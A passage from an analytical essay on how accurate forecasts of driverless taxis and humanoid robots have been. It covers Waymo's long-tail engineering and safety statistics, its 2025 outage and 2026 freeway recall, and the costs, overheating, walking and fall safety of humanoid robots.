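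His critics call this moving the bar. In the Hacker News discussion *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a reader called bhelkey accused Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering". bhelkey cited reports to California's regulator for 2024 that showed about 10,000 miles per disengagement for Waymo and about 28,000 for Zoox. Another reader, who claimed experience with such systems, answered that a disengagement means a return to full manual control, so those figures don't include remote advice. bhelkey accepted the correction and conceded that a car that needs help every five or ten minutes would not be level 4. A third reader defended Brooks by saying he had always meant the stricter level 5, but Brooks himself writes that level 4 was implied.

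Brooks's earlier wording supports the critics. In 2019, when he predicted that there would be zero Tesla taxis, he defined a truly autonomous taxi by three criteria: it has no human safety driver, members of the public choose the destination and pay, and it drives on ordinary streets alongside human-driven cars. Waymo meets all three today. He did not mention remote staff. He objected to them in his January 2024 update, after Cruise had admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. He may well have assumed in 2019 that no such staff would be necessary, but readers of his predictions could not have known that.

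In August 2026 Brooks relaxed his definition to count services with remote operators, though not cars with a safety driver in a front seat. He did this for his prediction about 50 cities, which he expects to be right under either definition. If he applied the same rule to his 2032 date, he could defend it only by pointing to Waymo's choice of pick-up points. Otherwise he would have to concede that he had been about eight years too pessimistic. The rule also matters for his earliest prediction because Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs a few weeks before 2021, though he could still answer that the suburbs are not a major city.

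Neither side can settle how much the cars do on their own unless it knows how often people help them. Brooks now expects the rate of human help to determine whether the companies make a profit, and that rate would have been a better criterion in 2018 than the word "driverless".

### What kind of mistake was it?

The most ambitious promises treated an open problem as an engineering problem with a known solution. For drivers to sleep, as Musk promised, a car would have to handle any road unaided, and as of January 2026 Brooks knew of nobody who claimed to have such a car. By his account, every trial of autonomous vehicles on public roads in 2019 had a safety person on board. No system had yet reached the required performance, so nobody had a sound basis for promising it within a year.

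Serving Christiano's ten cities required less, but it was also an open problem in 2016, because nobody had yet shown a driverless car good enough to serve the public in one city. Christiano didn't claim to know how anyone would solve it, but thought seven years might be enough. Waymo found a method that worked in Phoenix less than five years after his first bet, then took more than five years to go from one city to ten. A forecaster who had guessed the year of the first service exactly could therefore still have lost the bet by underestimating the engineering needed to expand. Urmson seems to have made this mistake when he expected tens of thousands of vehicles by 2024, although he also said the full transition would take 30 to 50 years.

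Forecasts have been more accurate where a company already had a working method. Waymo promised two new cities for 2025 and five for 2026, and it had opened all seven by February 2026. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) described going driverless in a new city as "once considered a technical feat" but now routine. Tesla had not yet shown that it could run a public service without safety staff. In October 2025 Musk said Tesla would have 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year, and a month later he said the fleet would only double, to about 60. He had also wanted to be in six more cities by then, but Tesla reached none of them. The two companies made these promises at about the same time and in the same business, so the difference in results probably has a lot to do with what each had already demonstrated.

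The comparison has limits. Cruise also had driverless cars on the road when it announced that it would expand to new cities, and it collapsed within months, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Christiano's second forecast had a shorter horizon than his first, which makes a small error easier. Measured by open access, the 2023 median was about nine months early over a 30-month horizon, and the original deadline was 39 months early over roughly 90 months, so the proportional improvement was modest. Waymo may also miss its own target of more than a million rides a week by the end of 2026, since the latest figure in December was still "more than 500,000".

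Brooks was right to expect delay, and almost all his "no earlier than" dates held, but he was wrong about the order in which changes would come. In 2018 he expected special lanes and areas closed to human drivers years before a taxi could pick people up freely on ordinary streets, and in 2019 he told a reader that autonomous cars would arrive through changes to infrastructure. Instead, Waymo developed cars that could drive on the streets as they were, while cities hardly changed them.

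## Why did driverless cars take so long after the first demonstrations?

In 1986, Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that could drive itself on roads. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, mentioned it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He also described riding around Palo Alto in about 2014 in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought a product was very close. Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public six years later, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

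Google's engineers had passed demanding tests even earlier. When the project began in 2009, they set out to drive 100,000 miles autonomously and complete ten 100-mile routes without a human intervening. They did both in about 18 months, according to Antoine Buteau, who collects notes on talks by Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov. Those tests couldn't show how often the car would fail in regular service, but a forecaster at the time could easily have concluded from them that the car worked and only needed refinement.

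### The long tail

The long tail is the many rare situations that together cause most of the remaining failures. Examples include a grill lying on the freeway and a police officer directing traffic by hand around a collision.

An individual driver will never meet most of these situations. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet an event that happens once in a million miles about every 80 years, on average. In early 2026, Waymo's cars were covering more than 4 million driverless miles a week, Dolgov told the podcast Cheeky Pint. At that rate, they would meet the same event about four times a week. There are also many such events. If a thousand different situations each arise once in a million miles, a car meets one of them every thousand miles, on average.

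This is why a good demonstration can be fairly easy to produce. Dolgov described an experiment called EMMA, in which Waymo's researchers took a model trained on general images and text and adjusted it to produce a path for the car instead of words. He said it drives "pretty darn well" in ordinary conditions but is orders of magnitude short of what a car with nobody in it needs. A company that sold driver assistance might need little more than this, because the human driver would handle the rare situations.

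### What Waymo added

Waymo first restricted where its cars drive. Its engineers define an operating domain, a set of conditions such as fog, snow, freeways and dense traffic, and check whether a city falls inside it. The first service ran in Chandler, Arizona, which Dolgov rates as medium to low in complexity. For the next version of the system, Waymo collected data across the United States and replaced many small learned models with a few large ones. Dolgov considers this the big jump that later let the company open several cities at once. Winter still takes separate work because the sensors need heaters and cleaning equipment, and the car has to control its motion on slippery roads.

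The cars also carry detailed maps that Waymo makes in advance. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as one more input, like a memory of the street. The computer can then concentrate on whatever has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The disadvantage is that someone has to map an area before the service opens and keep the map current, though Waymo has automated much of the updating.

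Each car has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Cameras can read signs and see the colour of a traffic light. Lidar works in the dark and gives a precise three-dimensional picture, while radar is coarser but works much better in fog and heavy rain. The computer continuously combines the signals from all three, rather than using one only when another fails. Dolgov described a car in San Francisco that slowed down for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. Laser pulses had bounced under the bus and returned a faint trace of the person's moving feet.

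Tesla relies on cameras. Karpathy, who ran Tesla's programme and so isn't neutral, thinks its approach is much more scalable. Waymo says its models saw far better with all three sensors than when engineers removed one or more. Waymo has an interest too, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the safety standards it wants everyone to adopt also favour the company with the longest head start.

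Engineers can't wait for every rare event to happen on a road, so they also create such events in simulation. The simplest simulation replays a recorded drive, but the other cars can't react. If the simulated Waymo brakes early, the car behind it still moves as it did in the recording. In a closed-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic responds, so engineers can test the consequences of a decision and train the driving model by reinforcement learning. Another model, which Waymo calls the Critic, checks both simulated and real trips for bad driving and helps score the results. On the road, a separate safety program checks each path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block dangerous ones.

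Even so, Waymo says nothing can replace miles with no human in the car, because a safety driver may compensate for a problem without noticing it. So a company has to put driverless cars on the road to find some of their safety problems.

### The march of nines

Karpathy describes this work as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. He says each added nine takes the same amount of work. Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there, which comes to 20 to 30 months per nine. At that pace, a company with a 90% demonstration would need seven to ten years to reach 99.999%.

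Dolgov described the work as much harder in a 2026 talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator. He said that a working demonstration is at best 1% of the work and that each further nine takes about ten times as much effort as the one before, according to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, an automated summary of the talk. The table compares the two rules, counting the work for the first nine as one unit.

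| Success rate | Failures per million trips | Total work if each nine costs the same | Total work if each nine costs ten times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3 | 111 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 4 | 1,111 |
| 99.999% | 10 | 5 | 11,111 |

Under Dolgov's rule, the demonstration is less than 1% of the work needed to reach three nines. Under Karpathy's, it would be 1% only if the product needed a hundred nines, which is absurd. But Dolgov may be measuring work while Karpathy measures time. If a company has ten times as many people, computers and cars for each new nine, it can do ten times the work in the same number of years. Google's first tests took about a tenth of the time it needed to build a large service, but probably a much smaller share of the total effort, because the early team was small. No company can keep growing tenfold,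 so if Dolgov is right, the later nines should eventually take longer as well as cost more.

The shape of the long tail determines which rule holds. Suppose engineers always fix the most common cause of failure first. If each cause is half as frequent as the one before it, every fix halves the remaining failures, so each additional nine takes three or four fixes, as Karpathy's rule implies. But if the frequency of the *k*th cause falls as 1/*k*², the failures left after *k* fixes fall only as 1/*k*. The total number of fixes must then grow tenfold for each additional nine, as Dolgov's rule implies.

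The evidence for either rule is thin. Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines Tesla had gained, and neither man gave a series of failure rates showing how much work each improvement took. Their rules are best read as engineers' impressions, which deserve some weight because both men watched the work for years.

The clearest figures from Waymo's history don't fit either rule. After its engineers worked with the Google Brain research team to apply deep learning to pedestrian detection, the error rate fell a hundredfold "within a matter of months", according to Waymo (2018). That improvement amounts to two nines, which would have taken three to five years at Karpathy's pace. Pedestrian detection is only one component of driving, and a car that does it well can still drive badly. But a new method can evidently remove many causes of failure at once.

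Nobody could have planned to use that method in 2009. Deep learning took off in about 2012–2013, as Waymo (2019) recalls, and Google happened to be investing heavily in both deep learning and cars. The next large advance was the transformer, a network design developed for language. Waymo adapted it to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's own path. More recently, models trained on images and text have helped with scenes outside the cars' usual training data. John Collison, host of *Cheeky Pint*, asked Dolgov whether Waymo could have succeeded in 2015 knowing what it knows now. Dolgov said no, mainly because the necessary advances in AI hadn't happened yet.

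By his account, driving was still an open problem when Google's cars passed their first tests. He gives the new methods only part of the credit, because building a working car from transformers also took good data, training procedures and ways of measuring how well the car drove. The company could plan much of that work.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Driving in the US results in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a rate so low that a company can't show that its car is as safe as a human driver with a few months of testing. If a driverless car were as dangerous as the average human driver, the chance of no deaths in *m* miles would be e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × *m*). This chance falls to 5% when *m* = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A company whose cars had driven that far without a death could say with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human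 drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in 2016. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take roughly 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or more than forty years at Waymo's pace in early 2026. Companies also keep changing the software, and it isn't obvious how much the miles driven by an old version count as evidence for a new one. The average death rate includes deaths on country roads and deaths caused by drunk drivers, so it isn't an ideal standard for a city taxi.

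Safety researchers therefore study less severe crashes, which happen often enough to count. Dolgov said in his Y Combinator talk that Waymo's cars had 17 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over more than 220 million driverless miles. That ratio probably rests on a small number of Waymo crashes. If, for illustration, Waymo had 3 where human drivers would have had 51, the count of 3 could arise by chance from a true average anywhere between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the real ratio might be anything from 6 to 80. Even at the low end, Waymo's cars would have far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

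Independent researchers have found a smaller advantage in a different comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, used federal crash data and found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than that of human drivers, according to the local news article *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. The institute's researchers warned that differences in reporting rules make such comparisons difficult. For instance, human drivers often settle minor bumps without reporting them, while driverless companies have to report many small crashes, which would make Waymo look worse than it is. Waymo also offered the public no freeway rides until November 2025, so its record is mostly from slower streets.

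Crash data can also miss a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet. The same article says the federal data for Phoenix contained four incidents on or near freeways and none in a construction zone. But Waymo had told the regulator that its cars drove into closed construction zones on Phoenix freeways six times in April 2026.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But many cars stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing, and Waymo suspended the service that evening.

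Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) traces the trouble to the cars' requests for remote assistance. A car at an unlit traffic light would sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

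A backlog like this can form quickly. Suppose fifty people each answer two requests a minute. Together they can handle 100, so if 120 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). *Axios* also noted that the outage had disrupted mobile networks, so cars might lose contact with the staff altogether. Waymo mentioned only the backlog in its explanation.

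Waymo began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders. These repairs address a known fault, which suggests an engineering problem, but the fault would have been hard to find by testing one car at a time. A car that needs help once in a hundred intersections may be a minor nuisance on an ordinary day, when the requests arrive separately, but in a power cut they all arrive together.

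Pictures of the gridlock also showed some taxis blocking others, according to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology. Better advice for each car at a dark traffic light would not be enough to clear a jam like that, because staff may have to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

San Francisco had more trouble on 4 July 2026, when disabled Waymos were probably at least partly to blame for massive congestion, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). The mayor then asked state regulators for rules on driverless taxis during large events and emergencies. It isn't clear whether the December repairs fell short or the cars had a different problem.

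### The freeway withdrawal of May 2026

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognize signs announcing closed ramps and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned about closures and responded to them. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips the next day.

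*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, gives two causes that could occur separately or together. The cars sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and sometimes drove into one because they gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. A car could therefore have recognized the cones and still driven between them. Fixing the first fault would not have fixed the second, which may be why the April measures didn't prevent the events in May.

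The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. New software improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed a car whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered one anyway. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public freeway trips first resumed on 29 July, in Phoenix.

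Waymo went from withdrawal to public service in ten weeks, which is quick for a safety fault. It found the causes and installed a repair in every affected car, so this was also an engineering problem. But construction zones are common, and Waymo had been preparing for freeways for years. In the same week, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of severe weather and cars driving into floodwater, SFist (2026) reported, even though it had issued a recall over flooding about two weeks earlier. The tail evidently still included situations that any local driver would expect.

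### Is driving solved?

Dolgov says Waymo has moved from scientific research to scaling. He told Collison that the core technology was good enough and that he couldn't think of any part of driving it didn't support. To bring the San Francisco system to London, he said, the remaining work was to collect data, adapt the system and check that it was safe. The recalls aren't necessarily inconsistent with his view, since he also said engineering remained to be done.

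Karpathy told Patel that self-driving was "nowhere near done". He thought Waymo's service was still uneconomical, with very few cars and a lot of hidden human help. "We haven't actually removed the person," he said, only moved them out of sight. He also suspected that the cars avoided parts of the city with poor phone signal, though he said he was guessing and didn't know the details of the system. Victor Tangermann also questioned the term "self-driving" in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026), after a congressional hearing in February 2026 discussed Waymo's remote workers.

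The two men disagree less than they seem to. High costs and a small fleet are engineering problems, because Waymo has a working method for taxis that serve mapped areas and can ask remote staff for help. A level 5 car, which would drive anywhere without such help, is still an open problem. Dolgov says the car's computer makes the driving decisions and doesn't depend on a live connection, but the power cut showed that a car can still get stuck in traffic while it waits for remote staff to answer.

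The cost of driverless cars could fall faster than their need for human help. Dolgov says Waymo's newest set of sensors and computers costs a fraction of what the previous one did, and is comparable in price to an expensive driver-assistance system. This is the company's own claim, and Waymo still has to pay for maps, depots, cleaning and staff.

Tesla may show whether all of Waymo's equipment is necessary. Waymo calls gradually turning driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit", while Karpathy expects large-scale self-driving to look more like Tesla's approach. In late 2026, Tesla's taxi service was still small, and so was Zoox's, which uses lidar as well as cameras. If Tesla can match Waymo's safety with cameras and without staff in or behind each car, driverless taxis could become much cheaper, but Tesla's driverless record is still too short to show whether it can.

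Karpathy and Dolgov also have different ideas of what counts as finishing the job. Dolgov wants people to be able to fly to any major city and take a Waymo wherever they want to go. Karpathy would consider the job finished when self-driving is so widespread that people no longer need a driving licence. Waymo could reach Dolgov's goal years before that.

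## Which problems of general-purpose robots have a known way forward?

Makers of general-purpose robots have to develop the body along with the software, whereas Waymo could buy a car with a known price and a tested chassis and concentrate on making it drive itself. Robot bodies have improved quickly, and most of their remaining problems look like engineering problems, although roboticists disagree about whether a full-size walking robot can be safe to stand next to.

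### Price and production

The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a Chinese company, fell by 72% in two years. The sales figures below come from the prospectus for its share sale, *招股说明书* (2026). The costs per robot are Unitree's total costs divided by the number sold.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price of a humanoid (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
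| Average cost of a humanoid (yuan) | 73,000 | 80,000 | 61,000 |
| Gross margin on humanoids | 88% | 69% | 63% |
| Robot dogs sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average cost of a robot dog (yuan) | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |

The 2023 price is an average of five robots, sold when hardly anyone else offered one, and Unitree says that batch isn't comparable with later years. From 2024 to 2025, the average price fell by 36%, partly because customers bought more of the smaller G1 model and partly because Unitree cut prices to meet competition. From 2023 to 2025, Unitree's cost per humanoid fell by only about 12,000 yuan, while the price fell by 427,000. Nearly all of the 72% price drop therefore came out of Unitree's margin, which can't fall by that much again.

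The robot dogs are better evidence of falling costs because Unitree was already making them by the thousand. Their average cost fell by 39% as sales rose sevenfold, although a cheaper consumer model accounts for some of the drop. Unitree credits better production methods, cheaper purchasing and its decision to make its own motors and joints. Its humanoids use some of the same parts.

Prices have also fallen over a longer period. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, told the Hindustan Times that one of his first humanoids cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s and that an equivalent Chinese machine now costs around $50,000. That is a fall of about 14% a year. Unitree's cheapest humanoid, the R1, starts at 29,900 yuan (roughly $4,200), according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*.

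These methods may not work equally well everywhere. Two robotics analysts interviewed by Schneider in *The Robots Are Here* discussed how China's motor factories and supply chains make its humanoids much cheaper than American ones. An American company knows what it would have to build, but building it may take years.

Production is growing quickly too. According to Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, UBTech, another Chinese maker, delivered 500 humanoids in 2025 and aimed to produce 10,000 in 2026. Musk has said Tesla could be making a million a year by 2030. A company starting from Unitree's 2025 sales would have to almost triple its output every year to reach a million by then, though Unitree's sales grew almost thirteenfold in 2025 alone.

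Factories therefore don't seem to be the main constraint at present. The Hindustan Times reports that, according to the research firm Counterpoint, more than three in five robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to buyers who wanted them for research, entertainment or recording data. Those buyers can use a robot that does no practical work, but the number of such buyers is limited. Unitree plans to spend nearly half the money from its share sale on developing the robots' "brain", according to *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026).

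### Motors

Ten years ago, the best-known humanoids used hydraulics, which are strong but heavy. A conventional electric joint uses a small, fast motor with many gears. The gears multiply the motor's force, but they also make the joint resist when something pushes back, so the shock of a stumble could break the gears.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) describes the motors that Sangbae Kim of MIT developed for his four-legged Cheetah robots. They give way under a blow, as a spring would, and turn current into force with little error. The computer can therefore estimate the force on a joint from the current in its motor, so the robot needs fewer separate sensors. These motors have become cheaper over the past decade. The consumer drone industry has also created a large market for small, efficient motors, which robot makers can adapt for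 arms and fingers.

How strong the motors must be depends on the job. Reflex Robotics, an American start-up, claims its wheeled robot can lift more than 11 kilograms with each arm, Inc. Russia reports. That would be enough for many warehouse goods, but a robot that supports an elderly person has to be much stronger. Engineers know how to build stronger motors, but these add weight, use more power and produce more heat.

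### Working a full shift

UBTech's Walker S2 can walk for about two hours or stand for four on one battery. It then changes the battery itself at a rack in about three minutes, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robot swaps its own battery to work 24/7*. Futurism's *Wild Video Shows Robot Changing Its Own Battery* gives the recharging time as 90 minutes, so a spare battery could recharge fully while the robot used another. The swaps would take up only about 2% of the robot's day. A factory with room for the racks could run such robots around the clock without waiting for better battery cells.

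Heat may be the harder problem. A human-sized robot gives off about twice as much heat as a person and can't sweat, and the blog Second Thoughts calls overheating a serious challenge for continuous work. An electric motor's force is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. If a robot holds twice the load, the motors supporting that load produce about four times as much heat, even if the robot stands still.

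On 2 November 2026, a Unitree G1 overheated in a race up Mount Tai in China, and staff carried it down on a stretcher. The course had more than 3,100 steps and climbed at least 600 metres, according to *A Humanoid Robot Got Carried Down a Mountain on a Stretcher* (de Boer, 2026). Lifting a 35-kilogram robot 600 metres takes only about 60 watt-hours. If, for illustration, the robot drew 300 watts for two hours, about nine-tenths of the energy would end up as heat. Nobody has said publicly which part overheated, and Unitree suggested that this development model may not have been tuned for the race. The failure suggests that overheating can be a problem in long tasks, but it doesn't show how often robots overheat.

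To work a whole shift, a robot has to lose heat as fast as it produces it. Engineers can use larger motors, fans or liquid cooling, or let the robot rest. I'd rate this problem at about degree II on Mankins's scale of difficulty for a robot that carries light goods, and higher for one that does heavy work in a hot kitchen.

Wires inside a robot's joint bend every time the joint moves, and eventually they break. Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, the Hindustan Times reports. A joint that runs 16 hours a day would reach that number in nearly five years if it bends every five seconds, or in less than a year if it bends every second. A rig that bends a wire twice a second would get there in about 116 days, so engineers can test the wire before they sell the robot. They can then change the wire's material or route and repeat the test, which makes wear one of the clearest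 engineering problems in robotics.

Still, a robot has many wires, gears and bearings, and the failure of any essential one can stop it. Brooks's stationary Sawyer robot logged more than 35,000 hours, so robot arms can last for years. Legs take an impact at every step, and Jacobs reports that continuous factory use will require more durable joints than the Walker S2 has. A maker that launched its first humanoid in 2024 can't yet have five years of service records for it. Bench tests can make up for some of the missing records, but they probably can't reproduce the effects of dust, grease and careless handling by customers.

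### How robots learned to walk

In 2015, humanoid robots constantly fell over at a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has. A year earlier, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026).

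Engineers used to write equations for a simplified robot, often treating a leg as an upside-down pendulum, and program each movement by hand. Now they mostly let a neural network learn to control the whole body in simulation. They start with a virtual copy of the robot that has the same weights, joint limits and motor strengths. Many times a second, the network receives the joint angles and the body's tilt, and gives each joint its next target position. A program adds points for moving at the right speed and subtracts them for falling. To teach a backflip, engineers can instead award points for matching a recording of a person doing one.

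The network begins with nearly random movements and improves by reinforcement learning. The training program can run thousands of virtual robots at once. If 4,000 of them practise at normal speed, together they gain more than five months of experience in an hour, and falls don't damage any hardware.

A network trained on a single virtual robot tends to exploit quirks of the simulator, so engineers randomize the physics. One virtual robot gets a slippery floor, another a heavier torso or a weak motor, and others receive late signals or sudden shoves. A network that stays upright in all these versions has a good chance of working on the real robot, whose exact properties nobody knows. The engineers then copy the network onto the real robot. If the robot falls, they compare its recorded movements with the simulation, correct the physics and train again.

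This method suits walking because a robot has the same body wherever it goes and usually touches only the floor, through its feet. A simulator can reproduce that fairly well. Hands are harder to simulate because they touch thousands of different objects. Kim's motors also mattered, since the real robot had to survive the mistakes it made after the transfer. He told Quanta Magazine that people had tried reinforcement learning earlier, but conventional robots broke.

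### The blind gymnast

A robot trained this way can perform a difficult routine without perceiving its surroundings. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. A well-practised gymnast might complete a routine blindfolded, but only if nobody has moved the mat. The robot can sense that its body is tilting and correct for it, but it can still trip over a kerb or walk into a child because neither was part of its training.

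Engineers can give the network camera images and add random kerbs to the simulation. This helps with kerbs, but someone has to think of each kind of obstacle. A more ambitious method uses a world model, a neural network that generates a realistic scene and predicts how it will change as the robot moves. Waymo already trains its cars partly this way. According to the Hindustan Times, world models perform poorly in situations outside their training data, so someone still has to record the real world.

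Humanoid robots still have trouble with some stairs and doorways. In early 2026, Quanta Magazine asked two roboticists whether their best-known humanoids could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, answered "Not reliably". Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, didn't think the problem was totally solved for its Atlas either. Both had worked on it for more than ten years. A robot can probably learn a particular staircase, but another may have loose carpet or a step of a different height. To get through a door, the robot must also control how hard it pushes.

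Walking on a flat factory floor is therefore an engineering problem. Getting around any building is closer to degree III or IV, because the method works in many places but nobody knows how far it will extend. A forecaster can learn little about this from a faster sprint, because the track is much the same every year.

### Costs outside the machine

Even where a method works, the robot may be the smaller part of the cost of deployment. Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots pays for the machine, and that the rest pays for installation and equipment that protects people from the robot (Jacobs, *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*).

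At that ratio, a robot at Unitree's average 2025 price of about $23,000 would cost $115,000 to put to work. Spread over three years of 2,000 hours each, the machine alone costs about $4 an hour and the whole installation about $19. Repairs, electricity and supervision are extra, and a robot that works more slowly than a person costs more for the same output. If Unitree halved its price and nothing else changed, the customer would save only 10% of the $115,000.

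Kelkar's ratio describes today's robots, many of them fast, heavy machines that need fences. Humanoids might avoid some of these costs because they weigh less. Bain's *Humanoid Robots at Work* adds that they fit into buildings designed for people, without extensive refitting. But McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* says that robots will need new safety systems to work without fences, and that existing international guidelines focus on robot arms. If a humanoid has to stay behind a fence, the customer loses much of the saving Bain expects.

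Reflex claims its robot is ready for work about an hour after it arrives, which would remove most of the installation cost. But the company achieves this by having remote operators in countries with lower wages control the robots, so the customer indirectly pays for their time instead. Inc. Russia reports that one operator can handle several robots, so the labor cost per robot depends on how often it needs help, as it does for driverless taxis.

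### Can people work next to a walking robot?

Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot because it can hit them if it falls. A person's tendons store energy at each step and return it at the next, so human walking needs little active control. Humanoids have stiff bodies and keep their balance with powerful motors. When a robot starts to tip, the motors put a lot of energy into the legs, which normally push against the ground until the robot is stable again. If it falls anyway, the legs can swing freely with that energy and hit whatever is nearby.

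Brooks also warns against judging large robots by small ones. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, so its limbs carry eight times as much energy at the same speed. He may even understate the danger, because the larger robot also falls from twice the height, which makes the energy of the fall sixteen times as large.

Manufacturers make their larger robots lighter than scaled-up small ones would be, though. The G1 is about 1.2 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms, while Tesla's Optimus is 1.7 metres tall and weighs 57, according to Jacobs. A G1 scaled up to the height of Optimus would weigh almost 100 kilograms. If each robot's centre of mass is at half its height, a falling G1 releases about 210 joules and a falling Optimus about 480, a little more than twice as much. A person of the same size would release the same energy, but people are softer and usually try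 to catch themselves.

Brooks agrees that lighter robots are safer and thinks many manufacturers have concluded the same. But he objects that lighter robots can't carry much or physically support an elderly person, even though elder care is one of the main arguments for building humanoids.

Wheels avoid most of the problem. Reflex puts the heavy battery at the bottom of its robot, so the robot stays upright without a complicated balancing system. The company also claims that its robot runs for more than 16 hours, compared with two or three for two-legged robots, and that its parts cost a half to a third as much. Brooks, whose own company makes wheeled robots, expects many future "humanoids" to have wheels. But wheeled robots can't climb stairs or step over clutter, so they can't serve every home.

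Soft covers reduce the force of a blow by making it last longer. If a metal arm with 50 joules of energy stops within 5 millimetres, the average force is 10,000 newtons. With padding that lets it stop over 5 centimetres, the force falls to 1,000 newtons. Padding does much less for someone trapped under the robot's weight.

Agility is keeping people away from its robots while it makes the robots safer. Under Brooks's 2025 essay, a commenter who appeared to work there wrote that regulators already accept separate work areas for robots, and that engineers were extending the safety standards to humanoids. The commenter called 24 months, which would be about autumn 2027, a conservative timeline for a robot that could leave its work area and share an industrial site with people. Brooks replied that all future timelines are conservative until they turn out not to be.

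The same commenter said that older versions of Digit walked with fibreglass springs, but the company now imitates springs by controlling the motors. This makes the robot easier to build and control, and it partly answers Brooks's complaint about stiff bodies. But an imitation spring stops working when the power goes off, which is also when a balancing robot is likely to fall.

There is little evidence either way on whether people can safely stand near these robots. Agility has hundreds of robots at work, but they work in areas separate from people, so their record can't show that standing beside them would be safe. Tesla let Optimus robots mingle with guests at an event in October 2024, but people were apparently controlling them remotely, and a single evening provides little evidence about rare accidents. Brooks hasn't dared to go near a walking Digit since one fell close to him a few years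 ago, but he gives no rate of falls or injuries.

The fall rate matters a great deal once there are many robots. If each robot falls once in 1,000 hours and works 2,000 hours a year, a fleet of 10,000 will fall 20,000 times a year. If one fall in 100 hits somebody, 200 people will be hit each year. A company could reduce that number by improving the robots' balance, and simulation may well help, but the company would need millions of hours of operation to show that serious injuries are rare.

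Brooks predicts that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be close to people through 2035 "without new types of mechanical systems", so a safe robot with a new kind of leg wouldn't prove him wrong. A light or wheeled robot may be enough for carrying boxes past co-workers, and the remaining work there looks like engineering. Helping someone out of bed is still an open problem for a walking robot because it requires strength and close contact at once. According to Brooks, no humanoid could give people any physical support as of January 2026.

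## What can general-purpose robots still not do?

Cheap, durable bodies don't help much if robots can't do useful work. Engineers measure that ability in manipulation, generalization, and tasks that last longer than a few minutes. Robots improved in all three in 2025 and 2026, but most of the figures come from the companies that built the robots.

### The Humanoid Olympics

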